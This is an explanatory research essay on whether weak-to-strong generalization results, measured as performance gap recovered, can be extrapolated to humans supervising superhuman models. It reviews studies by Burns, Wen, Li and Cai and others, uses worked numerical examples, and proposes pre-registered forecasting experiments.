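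A developer without correct answers for a task would have to find a method on another task that has them, then judge whether the method will transfer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) leave that judgement to people during the early stages of automated research. They also warn that people can be systematically wrong on such questions and that, unlike in most fields, a mistake may be discovered only after a developer has deployed an unsafe model.

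## Whether the curves can be extended to superhuman students

Researchers can measure recovery only on tasks that have correct answers, however good the training method is. A developer supervising a model more capable than any human would have to extend the curves beyond those tasks.

There is a reasonable case for extending the curves to superhuman students. Burns and colleagues tested supervisors and students many orders of magnitude of compute apart and found positive recovery in almost every pairing, and EleutherAI and others found the same with different models. The alignment plan behind the OpenAI work also assumes that people will need to supervise only moderately superhuman models, across a gap of at most about four orders of magnitude. If that is right, the experiments already cover gaps as wide as the one people would face. The results would then need to hold for a similar gap at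 a higher level of capability, with people in place of the small model.

The language results are somewhat encouraging because PGR rose with the size of both supervisor and student, so across a fixed gap in compute, it was higher for more capable pairs. On chess, PGR rose with the supervisor's size but fell with the student's, so scaling up both could raise or lower it. But people have no pre-training compute, and nobody knows where to place them on this scale. The gap between human supervisors and superhuman students might be wider than four orders of magnitude.

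### Three points and three curves

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers measure PGRs of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 at gaps of 1, 2 and 3. A straight line, PGR = 0.70 − 0.10 × gap, fits these points exactly. An exponential curve, PGR = 0.74 × e^(−0.203 × gap), misses each point by less than 0.01. A third curve follows the straight line until supervision suddenly fails at a gap of 5.

| Gap | Measured | Straight line | Exponential | Sudden failure |
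|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 | | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 6 | | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 7 | | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

At a gap of 7, the straight line predicts that the student does no better than its supervisor, while the exponential predicts that it still recovers almost a fifth of the gap. More precise measurements at the narrow gaps would hardly help distinguish the curves. If supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, a difference of 0.01 in PGR is 0.2 points of accuracy, and reducing the sampling error on one score to that size takes about 40,000 test questions. The sudden-failure curve is identical to the straight line up to a gap of 4, so no number of test questions in that range would distinguish the two.

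A benefit can also reverse just beyond the tested range. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, rated below 900 or 1,200. These models beat models without this training on puzzles well above the training range, often up to a rating of 1,500 or higher, but did worse on the hardest puzzles. Someone who tested only up to 1,500 would have missed the reversal.

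Researchers extrapolate successfully in a related field. Scaling laws use a language model's size and amount of training data to predict its loss, which measures its error at predicting text. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several such formulas to training runs that used little compute, then used them to predict the loss of 112 runs that used much more. The best general formula was off by 0.60% on average, while a standard one, the Chinchilla law, had 3.9 times the error. So even for a quantity as smooth as loss, the choice of formula made a large difference outside the fitted range.

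Scores on tasks are harder to predict. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted formulas to models whose compute differed by less than a factor of two, then tested the formulas across three orders of magnitude of compute. Many of the errors were near or below 5 points, which is good for a benchmark forecast. But when the accuracy gap is 20 points, a 5-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.25, more than the difference between any two of the curves at a gap of 7. The formulas also tended to overestimate scores slightly at high compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and on others gets worse before it improves. Any of the three scores used to calculate PGR could change direction in this way.

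### Human mistakes and human-level answers

Even a curve that fits the experimental results well might not apply to people supervising superhuman models. Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and that situation, both of which could make their results too optimistic.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" identifies imitation saliency as one way its experiments may differ from human supervision of superhuman models. Pretraining on human writing gives a model much more training in predicting what people say, including their errors, than in predicting the errors of a small language model. Human supervision might therefore teach a future student to answer as its human labeller would, even when it could answer correctly.

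A small experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how much this could matter. The supervisors were simple classifiers that used only some of the internal features that one of the team's models computes for a set of science questions. The students used all of the features, so they could reproduce any supervisor exactly. They hardly improved on their supervisors. But when the team replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy, the students were far more accurate than their labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the students corrected the random flips but reproduced the supervisors' mistakes.

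Both kinds of label had the same accuracy gap, but recovery was near zero with one and high with the other. A curve measured with small models as supervisors may therefore not apply to human supervisors if their mistakes are easier to learn. The confidence loss may not solve this. With that loss, average PGR was about 0.8 on the original tasks but only 0.046 when the researchers put the weak label into the question as a hint.

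The other difference is pre-training leakage. People had written about most of the tasks in the experiment, or similar ones, before the models were trained. The pre-training text probably included science questions like those in the tests, and its chess games came only from players rated at least 1,800. A student could therefore have learned from good answers before its weak supervisor labelled anything. Nobody has written superhuman answers, so a future model may have to work them out for itself, and knowledge gained that way may be harder to elicit.

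These differences may not lower recovery by the same amount at every gap, so the curve could change shape rather than just shift down. In OpenAI's tests, larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes, which helped recovery as the student grew. With human supervisors, a larger student may be better at predicting the mistakes and could copy more of them, which would hurt recovery as the student grew.

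### Attempts at a more faithful experiment

Researchers can respond by changing the experiment. For example, Burns and colleagues suggest letting third graders supervise the strongest current models and checking whether the results look similar.

The image experiment with AlexNet as supervisor was an attempt to remove the leakage. The DINO students had learned from images without category labels, so they hadn't seen the answers before, yet they still recovered roughly half of the gap. At least for images, then, recovery doesn't depend on having seen the answers beforehand. But because the supervisor was another neural network, the experiment doesn't address the problem of human mistakes, and results from only two students reveal little about the shape of the curve.

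Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, came closer to the real situation by using people as supervisors on a task that models do better. The task was to judge which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five people labelled 48 pairs for training and 100 for testing. They were right on 53.8% of the training pairs and 60% of the test pairs. A model prompted with correct labels reached 80%, but it did worse when prompted with the people's labels.

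So human labels left some of the model's superhuman ability unused, as the experiments with small models would predict. But with only 48 pairs, the sampling error is about 7 points, so labels that were 53.8% correct can't be distinguished from guesses. The result is also a single measurement at one capability gap, with a supervisor that provided almost no information.

The same study also tested a method that uses no supervisor. It searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, and rules out contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A. On the blog posts, it matched the 80% reached with correct labels. If this worked in general, the capability gap between people and the model would matter much less. But the method can only find a concept that is already salient to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the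 one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look too good. In those datasets, no feature stands out to the model more than truth, correct and incorrect examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages. In one, they picked one of two mathematical solutions at random and either added extra punctuation to it or told the model that somebody agreed with it. In another, at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, and the model had to recognise malicious ones. A third mixed mathematics with political opinions that are neither true nor false.

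No method, including training on easy questions with correct labels, was reliable on any of the three problems. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, for instance, most methods separated them by political leaning instead. Combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues did not train students on weak labels, so PGR can't be calculated from their results. But OpenAI's language datasets were also balanced and had clear answers, so the same doubt applies to curves measured on them.

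The training examples and the real work may also differ in subject or style. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found weak supervision much less effective when the test data came from a different source than the training data, and some students performed worse than their supervisors. People supervising a superhuman model would have to rely on this kind of transfer, since they would mostly label work they can follow and use the model for work they can't follow.

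### The missing ceiling

All these experiments, including the one with human supervisors, used correct answers to score the student. For work that nobody can evaluate, a developer would have no correct labels to train a ceiling model or to score the student and its human supervisors. Agrawal and colleagues note that such labels may be unavailable in principle for superhuman tasks. A developer could instead forecast the ceiling from easier tasks, but the resulting PGR would depend on two extrapolations.

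Human votes are a poor substitute for ground truth. In one of the tests by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, the model had to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and its choice was marked correct if it matched the majority vote of four people. A model with better judgement than those four people would lose points whenever it was right and the majority was wrong.

Agreement between the student and its supervisor doesn't show which is more accurate either. Suppose they agree on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Exactly one of them is right on each of the other 300, so the student could be anywhere from 30 percentage points less accurate than the supervisor to 30 points more accurate, depending on how many of those 300 it got right.

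EleutherAI therefore argues that supervising superhuman students this way would require a validation set, meaning some questions with a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision. Without one, a developer couldn't confirm that a student had generalised well.

### A gain of −1 or 3 from the same data

Li and Cai prove that unlimited unlabelled data doesn't remove this ambiguity. In their example, every question has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't represent *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. The correct answer is either *u*/2 + *v* or its negative, −*u*/2 − *v*.

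The table gives the average squared errors. The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's. A student trained on correct labels has an error of 1 in both cases, so the errors in the table are enough to calculate PGR.

| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 | −0.44 |
| −*u*/2 − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 | 0.29 |

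A developer without correct answers could see the same questions, weak labels and trained student in two different cases, one where the student is worse than its supervisor and one where it is clearly better. Li and Cai show that for any rule that uses only this information, there is a case where it gets the direction of the gain wrong at least half the time. The guarantee that a student gains at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor doesn't help here, because it assumes that the student can represent the correct answer.

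The missing information is small, however. For a single supervisor,

gain = average of (supervisor's answer)² − average of (student's answer)² − 2 × average of (correct answer × difference)

where the difference is the supervisor's answer minus the student's. Everything except the last average can be computed without correct labels. In the example, the first two averages are 6 and 5, and the difference is *v*. The last average is 1 in one case and −1 in the other, which gives gains of −1 and 3.

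A few correct labels are enough to estimate that average. In the example, the correct answer times *v* is always positive in one case and always negative in the other, so a single correct label would distinguish them. Real labels are noisier, and the number needed rises with the square of the required precision, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, roughly 100 labels were enough to get the direction of the gain right for every supervisor in a group whose labels raised the same question, with a 10% chance of any mistake. For 256 supervisors whose labels raised unrelated questions, it took 749.

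These numbers are encouraging for a developer who can afford expensive checks on a few hundred answers. But the checked answers must be a fair sample of the work, and the answers people can check will tend to be the easier ones. Even a fair sample can miss rare errors. If a dangerous kind of error affects one question in a thousand, there is about a 61% chance that 500 random checks will include none of the affected questions. The theory also covers only squared error and students that learn linearly, and Li and Cai tested it only on simulated data.

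### How researchers choose the pairs

The curves also depend on which models and tasks researchers include. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wanted a supervisor that beat chance, and EleutherAI left out datasets with no performance gap to recover. Both choices are sensible, because no method can learn a task from labels that contain no information about it, and recovery can't be measured without a gap.

Excluding more supervisor-student pairs at wide gaps than at narrow ones can distort a trend. These invented PGRs are for four tasks, and the supervisor falls to chance on two of them at the wide gap.

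| Task | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 (supervisor at chance) |
| D | 0.30 | 0 (supervisor at chance) |
| Average of all four | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Average without supervisors at chance | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Recovery falls on every task, but the average stays flat once the researchers exclude supervisors that perform at chance. A study that excludes supervisor-student pairs should therefore report how many it excluded at each capability gap.

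Nobody can choose human supervisors this way for work beyond human ability. The people who labelled the blog posts were barely better than chance, if at all, and a researcher who required an informative supervisor would have excluded them. Most of the small supervisors in these experiments had also trained on thousands of correct answers to the task they later supervised, which is practice people won't have had on problems no one can solve.

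### A forecast that could fail

Burns and colleagues list as a question for future work whether scaling laws could predict generalisation error across many orders of magnitude. To find out, researchers would measure recovery at several narrow gaps, then publish predictions for wide gaps before measuring them. Publishing first matters because, with enough formulas to choose from, researchers can always find one that fits the results afterwards.

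In the invented example, the useful measurements are at gaps of 5 and 7. At 5, the straight line predicts a PGR of 0.20, the exponential 0.27 and the sudden-failure curve 0. The supervisor and ceiling are 20 points of accuracy apart, so 0.20 and 0.27 differ by only 1.4 points, and a test would need about 3,300 questions to make that difference twice the sampling error on the student's score. At 7, the exponential is 3.6 points above the other two curves, and 500 questions would be enough to meet the same standard. A gap of 4 would be a poor choice because the straight line and the sudden-failure curve give the same prediction and the exponential is only 0.6 points higher.

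The researchers would need to change only the student, keep the training data and tuning effort the same at every gap, and forecast the shortfall as well as PGR. They would also need to repeat the test on several tasks. A single formula that predicted the results on most tasks within its stated margin would be evidence for a usable trend. There would be no trend to extend if each task needed its own formula and nobody could tell in advance which one, even if the individual curves looked smooth.

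A version of the experiment with human supervisors would deal with the two differences that Burns and colleagues describe. It needs tasks that 2026 models do better than people and that can be checked without relying on human opinion. These could be judging mathematical statements that a computer can formally prove or disprove, or predicting events whose outcomes aren't yet known. People would label the questions, a student would train on their labels, and the researchers would keep the correct answers hidden until the end. The labels would contain real human mistakes, and if the statements were new and the events still in the future, the answers couldn't have been in the pre-training text.

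Such a test would also be easy to extend, because the researchers could reuse one set of human labels for each new generation of models and publish a forecast before each model came out. They would need far more than 48 labels for the set to carry some information. They would also have to watch for selection bias, because statements that nobody manages to prove or disprove drop out of the test, and those may be the hardest ones.

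Nobody seems to have run the whole test as of October 2026, although several studies have done a part of it.

| Study | Forecast tested outside the fitted range | Weak supervision | People as supervisors on a task models do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skaling* | yes, for loss | no | no |
| *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* | yes, for benchmark scores | no | no |
| Engels and colleagues | no, extrapolated only | yes, by weak judges | no |
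| Goel and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Wen, Ankner and colleagues | no | yes | yes, at one gap |

Goel and colleagues come closest to a forecast with weak labels. They found that the similarity between student and supervisor before training predicted the later gain to some extent, but we can't tell from a correlation across 12 pairs of similar size whether a curve fitted at narrow gaps would hold at wide ones. The trial with Claude Sonnet 4 was a harder test because it moved a method to a much larger model with different data, and the method brought no clear gain. There had been some warning of this in the small-model experiments, where one of the agents' methods failed when moved from chat preferences to code, but nobody could have predicted from that failure how much a method would gain on a larger model.
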